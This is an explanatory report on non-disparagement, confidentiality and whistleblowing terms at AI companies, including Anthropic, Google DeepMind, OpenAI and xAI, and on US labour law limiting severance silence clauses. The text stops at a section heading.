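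Removing the clause from standard agreements does not release people who have already signed. This matters most for employees outside the United States whose employment contracts included the clause, because some of them may still have worked at Anthropic when it changed its templates. They would have needed an amendment or a release, and McCandlish mentioned neither. The company was still working through its agreements then, and the statement included no completion date. Anthropic later added a commitment on non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models.

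### The exception for mutual agreements

The second comment included an exception, in which McCandlish wrote that the company would "continue to honor all of Anthropic's non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations", and gave mutual agreements as an example. Read literally, this is about what Anthropic owes to other people. If it had promised not to disparage a former employee, it would keep that promise, even though the employee could now talk about the agreement.

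On this reading, the exception does not harm former employees and may protect them. OpenAI's exception was quite different, since it did not release people whose non-disparagement provisions were mutual. Some readers may have thought Anthropic meant the same, and McCandlish did not say what happened to the employee's half of a mutual agreement. The permission to disclose and the assurance about safety applied to anyone who had signed, so they presumably covered people with mutual agreements. In other respects, the employee's promise seems to remain in force unless Anthropic releases them individually. Anthropic might reasonably want to be released from its own promise in return, and the employee would then have to decide whether speaking openly was worth letting Anthropic do so too.

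The exception also limits what the company can disclose. If Anthropic has promised a former employee that it will keep their agreement confidential, it can't tell anyone that they signed. The public would then have to learn this from the employee, so a complete list of signatories is unlikely to appear.

### Criticism and reporting policies since 2024

Critics have also objected to the timing. One reader said that Anthropic should have disclosed its agreements when the OpenAI story broke, instead of waiting for Habryka to connect the dots and build "social momentum for scrutiny". The later critic who reported the rejected request wrote that Anthropic had corrected its practice only once it became public.

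If McCandlish gave the right date, the criticism is not quite fair, because Anthropic had begun changing its agreements by June 1, two weeks after the first OpenAI report and about a month before Habryka's claim exposed them. But there is no public sign that it told existing signatories anything during that month, and they still believed that they could not even mention their agreements. For them, the critic is right that nothing changed until the claim became public.

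Anthropic has also tried to show that staff can raise concerns inside the company. In the first comment, McCandlish pointed to an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee then explained that a two-page document linked to an outside reporting platform, where the person reporting received a password and could return later to exchange messages. The link was public, so former staff could use it too.

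Reports went by default to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Anyone who didn't trust that officer could instead go to the board's contact, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Several readers wanted a way to report to someone less close to the chief executive, and the employee agreed to suggest adding another board member.

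Anthropic took longer to publish its rules. In November 2025 it still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although it had told the institute that its internal policy protected people who reported externally. Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which had campaigned for such publication since July 2025, called the policy partial. It asked how the policy fitted with Anthropic's rules on other kinds of wrongdoing and how far it covered research partners and the extended workforce. It also asked what legal basis Anthropic had for stating that the law protects people who raise these concerns internally.

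That last question matters because a company can rewrite its own policy but not a law. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its handling of whistleblower complaints after similar steps by Anthropic, which suggests that publication puts some pressure on competitors. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. An internal reporting line also doesn't replace the right to criticise in public, because it lets a former employee warn the managers who made a decision but not the customers or legislators who might make them change it.

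Terms for departing staff might also appear in the documents for Anthropic's planned public share sale, since equity documents can contain promises that staff overlook. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describe a new class of stock for employees that carries votes on a few matters and has no economic value. Those pages do not mention exit terms. The filing came with 33 exhibits, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) highlights chip financing, a cap on Amazon's stake and Google funding that depends on revenue targets. It is unclear whether anything in the offering documents restricts what former employees may say.

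One recent departure shows that at least some former staff can criticise the company openly. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, with a post warning about the dangers of AI. The post drew more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process".

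Coxon's openness is consistent with Anthropic having stopped asking for these promises, but it is not strong evidence of that. He resigned after a short time, so he might not have been offered severance even under the old terms, and his criticism was about safety, which Anthropic had already said it would tolerate. Criticism on another subject from someone who took severance after June 2024 would be stronger evidence.

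## What does Google DeepMind's lifetime clause forbid, and what did Google change in 2026?

Some of Google DeepMind's staff in London have employment contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. In early November 2026, two weeks after an engineer resigned and openly ignored the clause, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. Google also changed its terms for new hires but left the clause in existing contracts.

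### A promise made on joining

DeepMind's staff in London accept the clause when they take the job, and it still applies when they resign, whether or not they sign anything else. OpenAI's staff made their promise when they left, so they could still refuse, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

New employees make the promise before they know what they might want to criticise, whereas someone who signs a separation agreement at least knows what the company has done so far. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she then knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with Israel in 2021. Three years after she joined, Google agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work.

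The BBC reported on the restriction on October 21, and the *Washington Post* did so on November 3. The *Post* had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Other outlets that summarised the *Post*'s report paraphrase the clause without quoting it, so it is unclear whether it bans all criticism or only "disparaging" remarks, whether it exempts reports to regulators, and what Google could claim from someone who broke it.

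The best public description comes from Liguori, who told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's report at length. Employees also told the BBC that their contracts forbid them to criticise Google publicly while they work there, so the restriction seems to begin on their first day.

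Nobody has said how many people signed. International Business Times refers to "some" London employees, whereas The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* treats the clause as if it applied to everyone at DeepMind. The narrower version is safer because the *Post* had seen only one contract. The A.V. Club also calls the clause an NDA and says it stops staff from sharing what they know about the dangers of AI, which conflates non-disparagement with confidentiality. Unpublished test results would normally come under a confidentiality clause, and nobody has reported that Google changed its confidentiality terms.

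### Liguori's resignation as a test of the clause

Liguori worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she began campaigning inside the company against Project Nimbus. She says a senior manager turned down her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She also posted links to news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language".

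In April 2026 Liguori and more than 600 colleagues signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reject classified military work. Google signed the Pentagon agreement anyway. Liguori stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned on October 20 with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human". By the following day, the BBC and The Intercept had published interviews in which she criticised Google by name.

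She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". An employer can't fire people who have already resigned, but under a lifetime clause they face the threat of a lawsuit for the rest of their lives.

Liguori told the BBC in her defence that "talking about facts is not criticizing". That defence may be weak, because American courts have often treated true statements as disparaging, though it is unclear how a British court would read her contract. Much of what she said was also opinion. She told the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there, and in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) she said, "I'm so disgusted by Google." If the clause bans criticism, as she says it does, she almost certainly broke it.

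She had less reason to worry about confidentiality, because newspapers had already reported on both contracts she objected to. Her case therefore mainly tests the non-disparagement clause.

There are no reports that Google took action against her. This shows that one person could break the clause very publicly and go unpunished for at least a few weeks. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to someone less visible, or to someone who criticised Google on a subject with less public sympathy. Suing a new mother over a BBC interview about war would have drawn much more attention to her criticisms. But the prospect of publicity doesn't always stop a company. Meta acted against Sarah Wynn-Williams in the week her book came out.

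Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had resigned earlier in October over similar concerns. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" to deploy AI safely in military settings. It is unclear whether Kirsch's contract contained the clause.

### What Google told its staff

The two resignations prompted colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK, and Ette Media reports that they found similar lifetime clauses. Their need to check suggests that some had forgotten the clause or never noticed it, so the publicity may at first have made some of them more careful. Others clearly knew already, because they had told the BBC that their contracts made them afraid to speak.

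Wilkins reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The two who spoke to the *Post* did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

Google said it does not use the clause against former employees, but accounts of this assurance differ. International Business Times reports that Google "does not enforce" the restriction, The A.V. Club that it "doesn't plan to", and Breese that an executive told British staff it "will not". The first describes what Google has done so far, and the second is an intention that could change. Only the third is a promise not to enforce the clause, and it may or may not be legally binding. The executive's full statement does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how firm it was or whether it had exceptions.

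As reported, Google's promise seems to cover any criticism by someone who has left, including complaints about military contracts or the treatment of staff, whereas Anthropic's 2024 promise covered only safety concerns. But the executive made Google's promise to British employees, and it is unclear whether Google wrote to people who had left before November, so someone who resigned in 2022 may know of it only from the news.

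The accounts also disagree about new contracts. The A.V. Club says that Google has begun removing the clause from them. But IBTimes UK reports that Google said new hires would no longer face restrictions after their employment ends. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), a Brazilian account of the *Post*'s report, also says that the clause in new contracts no longer applies after an employee leaves. If so, Google shortened the clause instead of deleting it, and new employees still can't criticise the company in public while they work there.

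| Who | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| British staff on the new terms | Probably still restricted | Free of the clause |
| British staff on the old terms | Restricted | Clause remains, but Google says it won't enforce it |
| People who left before November 2026 on the old terms | Not applicable | Clause remains, but Google says it won't enforce it |
| Staff in the United States | Unclear | Unclear |

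It is also unclear when Google changed the terms for new hires. In *'Nice face of the devil'*, openDemocracy's version of the article, Breese (2026) calls the outcome a "U-turn" and credits Liguori's resignation. It is plausible that her resignation led to the assurance, which came two weeks later during a staff protest, but the new contracts could have been in preparation for longer.

On November 9, Ette Media still described the result as an assurance from an executive and did not mention any amendment to existing contracts. Google may have gone further since then, but there is no public sign of it.

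### Why staff still want the clause removed

Google told the *Post*, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." It told the BBC that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and that it has strict policies against retaliation. If those channels work well, the clause matters less, because a researcher who sees a danger can tell someone able to fix it.

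The experience of Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who tried to stop the Pentagon agreement from inside, is mixed evidence on this. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes posting critical messages in a discussion channel, organising a petition that about 250 colleagues signed, and emailing three chief executives within Google, none of whom replied. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for overseeing military contracts. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed Turner on to their own staff, who were enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and Google signed the agreement before they gave one.

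This is Turner's side of the story, and Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify the private conversations. But even on this account, Google allowed a lot of internal dissent, though the dissent didn't change the decision. An internal channel can't guarantee that managers will agree, and employees who have tried one and lost are the most likely to want to go public. Liguori had also spent months trying to persuade colleagues and executives before going public.

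Staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts because they think executives' assurances don't make clear what they can safely say. One employee replied that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people. The argument also applies if Google could enforce the clause but has decided not to, because a clause it never intends to use can only affect people who haven't heard of the assurance or don't trust it. Those are also the people whom deleting the clause would most easily reassure.

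The risk to Google's reputation is a better reason to trust its assurance over the next few years than over a lifetime. Google gave the assurance through a national newspaper and could reasonably argue that breaking it would badly damage the company's reputation. But a researcher who leaves at 30 might have to rely on it for another 50 years, long after the executive who gave it has gone, and under managers who may see the matter differently.

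Google's reasons for keeping the old wording are not public. Amending many contracts would take some work, but a company can release people by letter, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff in 2024. Google's lawyers may just have been cautious, or the company may have wanted to keep the clause for an extreme case. If the company did want that option, the staff are right not to treat the assurance as equal to a release.

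Current employees can also object that the assurance does nothing for them until they leave. A researcher who wants to warn the public about a model and keep working on its safety still has to choose between the two, unless British whistleblowing law protects the warning.

### Do Google's American staff have the same clause?

The public evidence does not show whether contracts outside Britain contain the clause. The reports that describe actual contracts concern London, and the executive gave the assurance to British staff. That might be because only British contracts contain the clause, or because the protest happened to start in Britain.

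Turner, who worked for DeepMind from San Francisco, has criticised Google by name in a long essay that doesn't mention a non-disparagement promise. Turner accuses senior managers of abandoning their ethical commitments, and explains that the essay omits some supporting material because Turner would not quote private remarks without permission. It would have been natural to mention a contractual ban on criticism there too, if Turner had known of one.

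This is weak evidence that Turner had not signed such a clause. Liguori's case shows that people who criticise Google openly may still have promised not to. Turner might also have signed a clause and forgotten it, as some British colleagues apparently had, or thought it unenforceable in California. One researcher's contract also wouldn't show what Google asks of its other American staff.

Criticism from current employees doesn't help much either. Fortune (2026) reported in May that several had publicly attacked the Pentagon deal, including Turner, who wrote on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this". They may have had no clause, or they may have had one and decided to take the risk.

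### Can garden leave delay criticism?

DeepMind also restricts where some people can work after they resign. In April 2025, HR Grapevine (2025), citing former employees interviewed by Business Insider, reported that the company routinely enforced non-compete clauses of up to 12 months. It usually kept paying people's salaries during that time. The length of the non-compete depended on their seniority and how important their work was to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

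Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and become a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote that "every week one of you reaches out to me in despair" to ask how to escape these terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Non-competes are unenforceable in California, so they matter mainly to staff in Britain.

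A non-compete could affect when someone is free to criticise Google, though it does not itself forbid criticism. Both of Google's 2026 changes depend on the date a person's employment ends. The assurance covers people who have left, and the new contracts lift the restriction when a person leaves. Someone serving a non-compete at home on full pay may still be employed, and so still restricted.

This depends on whether the person is on a notice period or under a non-compete. During a notice period, the employment contract continues, even if the company tells the person to stay at home. A non-compete usually begins after employment ends, even if the company keeps paying the person. De Freitas's post mentions both "notice periods and noncompetes", which suggests that DeepMind combines them, but it is unclear how it divides the 12 months between them.

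Suppose a researcher on the new terms resigns on January 1, 2027, and can't join a competitor for a year. If the whole year is notice, they remain an employee and can't criticise Google until January 2028. If the notice period is three months and a nine-month non-compete follows, they can criticise it from April 2027. The pay and the ban on joining a competitor could be the same in both cases. Even in the second case, they might keep quiet while they are being paid, particularly if they think Google could stop the payments. Any delay would probably be longest for senior people working on Gemini, who are also likely to know the most about its risks.

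Not everyone waits before criticising Google. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported on June 12 that René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security, had resigned over the military contracts and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Turner understood that Mayrhofer's notice period would run until August. But Mayrhofer did not work for DeepMind, and it is unclear whether he had promised not to criticise Google.

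Liguori also spoke to the press while she was still an employee. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that she told Bloomberg that Google had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, "But it's all left very broad". Her comments were much milder than those she made after resigning in October. She may have held back because she still worked there, or she may have become angrier later.

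## What is known about the terms at OpenAI, xAI and other AI labs?

OpenAI went further than Google or Anthropic. In May 2024 it released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement promises, but not those with mutual agreements, and its confidentiality terms stayed in force for everyone. Much less is publicly known about other labs. xAI's confidentiality terms became public when it sued a former engineer, but there is almost no public information about the terms at Mistral and the leading Chinese developers.

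### What OpenAI's message promised

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they might have signed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. (Non-solicitation terms usually bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues or winning over customers.) The quoted passages do not mention tender offers, so former employees could still have worried that OpenAI would let them keep their shares but not sell them.

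OpenAI did not send everyone the same wording. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person quoted an email in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That is a non-enforcement promise covering the whole agreement, presumably including the concealment clause. Someone who had worked there in 2017, when it was a non-profit and staff had no equity, received a message "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision", which is a release from only those two clauses. Beth Barnes's email combined a release from the same two clauses in the exit agreement with a non-enforcement promise for other documents.

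The narrower wording left the 2017 employee under a duty not to acknowledge that the agreement had ever existed. They noticed this when they wanted to announce the release, and said nothing publicly until they had asked HR for permission and received it. Most people probably wouldn't have been this careful, but anyone who was and didn't write to HR would have been free to criticise OpenAI but unable to tell anyone that they were.

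### How many people did it reach?

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority of past employees", without giving a number. Soon afterwards, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, out of the 500 or more who might have signed. The post concluded that OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone.

Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, disagreed in the comments. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later reported that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let OpenAI single them out. Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email, but could reliably get a release by writing to HR.

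I find Piper's evidence more convincing than the count of five. Most people who receive an email like this have little reason to announce it, and OpenAI would have gained little by secretly holding back releases it had just promised in public. Some people the post listed had no release to announce because they had never signed. For example, OpenAI had never offered the agreement to Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Still, half a dozen people willing to talk to a journalist are a small and unusual sample. Someone who left in 2018 and doesn't follow AI news may still believe their non-disparagement promise applies.

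### Why did OpenAI leave out mutual agreements?

OpenAI did not explain the exception in its statement. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had also made promises in these agreements. If it released only the former employees, they could criticise OpenAI while it still couldn't criticise them. It also couldn't simply cancel both sides' promises, because some former employees might want to keep the protection they had negotiated. But this doesn't fully justify leaving them out, because OpenAI could have let each of them choose between keeping the agreement and ending it for both sides. It is unclear whether OpenAI offered that choice privately.

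Piper, a well-informed journalist, wrote that the people with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and "likely also Anthropic leadership". Piper did not say how they knew about Sutskever, and the claim about Anthropic's founders is a guess. Another commenter asked whether Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, who had all left OpenAI for Anthropic, were still under such an agreement. Jacob Hilton guessed that the exception covered only that original group and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

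If these commenters are right, the exception affects few people, but they are among those who knew OpenAI best. Several now lead its competitors, including Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence. He would be barred from criticising OpenAI's published safety policy, even though a junior engineer who left in 2022 could do so.

OpenAI has kept an exception for some mutual non-disparagement agreements. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* of July 2024, five senators asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce "permanent non-disparagement agreements". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that it would not, except in specific cases of a mutual agreement, according to NDTV. The senators also asked OpenAI to remove "any other provisions" that it could use to penalise employees for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network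 News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. NDTV's account of the reply doesn't mention an answer to that request.

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, the company said it had no non-disparagement clauses in its employment, separation or settlement agreements, except where a current or former employee "has entered a mutual non-disparagement agreement". It had used the same words a year earlier. This statement goes further than the May 2024 promise, which covered only standard exit papers and existing obligations.

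However, the answer would still be true if OpenAI were offering new mutual agreements to people leaving today. A mutual agreement also isn't necessarily balanced, since a company could make an ordinary clause mutual by adding a short promise that a few named executives will not disparage the former employee. I know of no sign that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the agreements or learning how many there are.

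### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

By July 2025, OpenAI was the only company assessed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after the press exposed its exit terms. The first public version, from October 2024, listed AI safety as a ground for complaint only where someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy. An employee's concern that a lawful product launch was dangerous counted as a complaint about a "business or policy decision" and went to the team responsible for that decision.

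The January 12, 2026 version partly fixes this by adding a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The company stresses that this review is not a formal investigation.

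Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The new version adds legislators such as Congress to the list of authorities, and mentions California's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. The list doesn't include journalists. Outside the European Union, the policy gives no protection for going to the press, and it lists "media leaks" of confidential information as an example of misconduct.

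In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they protect disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the option for full protection, then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The option overstates the policy's protections, and the note is much closer to the policy's terms.

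OpenAI's policy covers former employees less fully than current ones. Its definition of personnel includes employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services, but the policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. Asked in the survey whom they protect from retaliation, Anthropic and Meta included former employees and OpenAI did not. Yet OpenAI wrote when it announced the new version that confidentiality agreements still prohibit both current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures".

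### xAI's terms, before and after SpaceX bought it

The best evidence about the terms at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from its August 2025 lawsuit against Xuechen Li, an engineer whom it accused of copying trade secrets before leaving for OpenAI. The complaint quotes from the confidentiality agreement that every employee must sign to be hired. The agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, and it applies "during and after" employment. Employees may disclose such information only if their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it.

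They also agree in advance that any breach or threatened breach would cause xAI "immediate and irreparable injury". A company seeking an injunction usually has to persuade a judge of this, so the wording helps xAI make that case.

When they join, xAI employees agree to sign a "Termination Certification" on leaving if the company asks for it. It confirms that they have kept to the agreement and returned the company's documents, and it lets xAI check any personal computer they used for confidential work. Li signed one on his last day. The complaint's description of the two documents does not mention a non-disparagement clause, but this is only weak evidence that there isn't one. xAI was accusing Li of taking files, so its lawyers had no reason to bring up a clause about criticising the company.

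xAI has denied using restrictive clauses. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), companies said whether any of their agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns. xAI chose "No". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement it took to court a month later. Suppose Grok, xAI's chatbot, did badly on an unpublished test of whether it would help someone make a weapon. A competitor could plausibly use the details, so a cautious engineer would conclude that the agreement forbids revealing them.

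xAI may have answered "No" because it thought the question covered only clauses aimed specifically at safety concerns, or because its agreement contains an exception for whistleblowers that did not need to be quoted in the complaint. But OpenAI answered the same question by acknowledging that its confidentiality clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure". If xAI overlooked its main confidentiality agreement when it answered, its "No" is also weak evidence that it had no non-disparagement clauses. xAI said its whistleblowing policy protected only current employees and did not allow anonymous reports.

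The denial is also out of date, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey that year, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In March 2024 an official at the National Labor Relations Board filed a complaint alleging that SpaceX had made severance pay conditional on unlawful confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, according to Morris's *Elon Musk made SpaceX workers sign illegal severance agreements, NLRB says* (2024). The severance agreements also stopped workers from joining class-action lawsuits, according to Claims Journal (2024).

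The law firm Wilentz's *Update on Severance Agreements* (2024) adds that the complaint concerned employees nationwide, and that SpaceX sued in response, arguing that the board's actions were unconstitutional. These allegations concern SpaceX's own agreements, two years before it owned xAI. Companies often move employees of a business they acquire to their own standard contracts, but it is unclear whether SpaceX has done this at xAI.

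Former staff have said little that clarifies the terms. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining about Grok's safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His allegation does not address what xAI asks people to sign.

Six of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). One of them, Jimmy Ba, thanked Musk and said he would stay close "as a friend of the team". People may write such messages because they left happily, hold valuable shares or are bound by a non-disparagement clause.

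### Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral

The institute's index doesn't cover Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, so neither company has had to answer the institute's question about restrictive clauses. Their terms are best treated as unknown. The founders who came from OpenAI might have copied its contract, or avoided it after seeing the damage it did.

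Mistral, the French developer, is in the index but did not return the 2026 survey. It says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of NDA disputes, changes to NDAs, or internal leaks at Mistral. The lack of such records doesn't establish whether Mistral's contracts contain a non-disparagement clause.

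### The leading Chinese developers

The evidence on Chinese developers is just as thin. The index covers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business, but not others such as Moonshot. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the 2026 survey. Z.ai, previously called Zhipu, responded but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, as it had in 2025. A company might skip such questions because it has something to hide, or because it sees no benefit in discussing its contracts with an American non-profit.

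The institute scored companies out of ten on whether they explicitly state that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. xAI, Mistral and all three Chinese companies scored zero, but the institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so a zero does not necessarily mean that a company silences its staff. Google scored nine, although at least some of its London staff had promised never to criticise it. That score may well have been fair, because the scores cover only safety whistleblowing, and a company can allow that while forbidding ordinary criticism.

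Alibaba is the one Chinese company in the index with a documented case of employees going public, though the case concerned sexual assault, not AI. In August 2021 an employee accused her manager and a client of assaulting her, after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but three months later it also fired her, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. It dismissed ten other employees who publicised the case internally. Alibaba's code of ethics promises that people who report breaches will not suffer retaliation. These were current employees, whom the company could dismiss, so the case is not evidence about exit terms.

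### How strong is the evidence for each company?

A contract is the best evidence of wording, but only for the people who signed that version. A company's statement is strong evidence when the company admits something embarrassing, as Anthropic did, and much weaker when it denies having a clause and outsiders can't check. First-hand testimony from a named person is usually better than an anonymous report, because the person has a reputation to lose and readers can judge what they were in a position to know. The grades in the table are for the strength of the evidence, not the strictness of the terms.

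| Developer | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before May 2024 | Document | Lifetime non-disparagement and concealment clauses |
| OpenAI, since May 2024 | Company statement, with first-hand testimony about the releases | No non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Company statement and first-hand testimony | Non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements until 2024, at least some of them secret |
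| Google DeepMind | First-hand testimony, and a contract that a newspaper reviewed | A lifetime clause in some British contracts |
| xAI, confidentiality | Document, quoted in a court filing | A duty that continues after employment |
| xAI, non-disparagement | Company statement from 2025 | A denial, from before SpaceX bought the company |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Nothing in the institute's index | No conclusion either way |
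| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Outside the index | No conclusion either way |

The table gives anonymous reports less weight than they had in practice. Oliver Habryka's claim about Anthropic would have earned a low grade on the day he posted it, but it led the company to confirm the main points within days.

### Why is the record thickest where former staff write in public?

In April 2024, nothing was publicly known about OpenAI's terms, although the company had used lifetime non-disparagement clauses since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. While the concealment clause worked, OpenAI looked to outsiders like a company with no such terms.

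At OpenAI, a few people began to talk, and each disclosure made the next one easier. Piper's report gave former employees a reason to compare their contracts in public. Many of them already wrote on LessWrong, where the argument over Anthropic's agreements also took place. The open letter of June 2024 came from a similar group, with 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer.

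The senators questioned OpenAI about its non-disparagement agreements because newspapers had written about them, and its answers added to a record that was already the longest in the industry. The length of the record doesn't establish that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the harshest terms. They may have, but their terms may also be better documented because they employed many people who were used to arguing about AI companies in public under their own names.

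A company's age and language probably matter too. A company founded in 2024 has had fewer people leave than one founded in 2015. Chinese employees may discuss their contracts in Chinese, on sites that English-speaking researchers rarely read, so the institute could have missed something that is well known in China.

xAI is a partial exception, because its staff do sometimes leak. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained internal documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok, and gave xAI "perpetual" rights to the data. If xAI's exit papers were as aggressive as OpenAI's had been, someone might have leaked those as well. That is a small reason to doubt that they are, but people who have left may no longer have access to internal documents, and may have more to lose. Without leaks or public writing, the terms come out mainly when a company goes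 to court, and then it quotes only the clauses that help its case.

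## Which US laws limit what a separation agreement can silence?

Several federal and state laws together limit what a US company may pay a departing employee to keep quiet about. Each law usually protects statements about one subject, such as harassment, or to one listener, such as a regulator. Whether someone may make a particular statement depends on whom each law covers, which subjects it protects, who will hear the statement, and how the law treats a clause that exceeds its limits.

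Suppose a 44-year-old research manager leaves an AI developer in California. The manager ran a team of eight, hired its members and assigned their work. In return for severance pay, the manager signed a promise never to disparage the company. A newspaper later reports that the company cut a safety test short to release a model on time. The release broke no law, but the manager wants to say publicly that it was reckless. Because the newspaper has already published the facts, the main obstacle is the non-disparagement clause.

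### The labour board's rule on severance agreements

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees, unionized or not, the right to act together to improve their pay and working conditions. They keep this right after they leave, and it can protect what they tell colleagues, legislators and journalists.

The leading decision on severance agreements is *McLaren Macomb* (2023), from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act. Judge Gollin later applied its rule to Meta's layoff agreements. In June 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, permanently laid off 11 people and offered them severance pay if they signed an agreement. All 11 signed, promising never to make statements that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital and to keep the agreement's terms confidential, with a few exceptions. Anyone who broke either promise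 would owe the hospital damages and legal fees.

The board held that the hospital had broken the law just by offering this agreement, whether or not anyone signed it or was silenced by its clauses. The board reasoned that if a violation required a signature, companies would have an incentive to try unlawful terms, because the board could step in only after an employee had accepted them and then complained.

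The non-disparagement clause was too broad because it had no end date, protected the hospital's affiliates and staff as well as the hospital, and did not define disparagement. Read literally, it even stopped people from saying that the hospital had broken labour law. The Act lets employees criticise their employer in a labour dispute unless the criticism is "disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue", so a company could probably forbid statements of that kind. The board said that any waiver of employees' rights must be "narrowly tailored" but declined to define the phrase.

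### A more recent case, and what counts as notice

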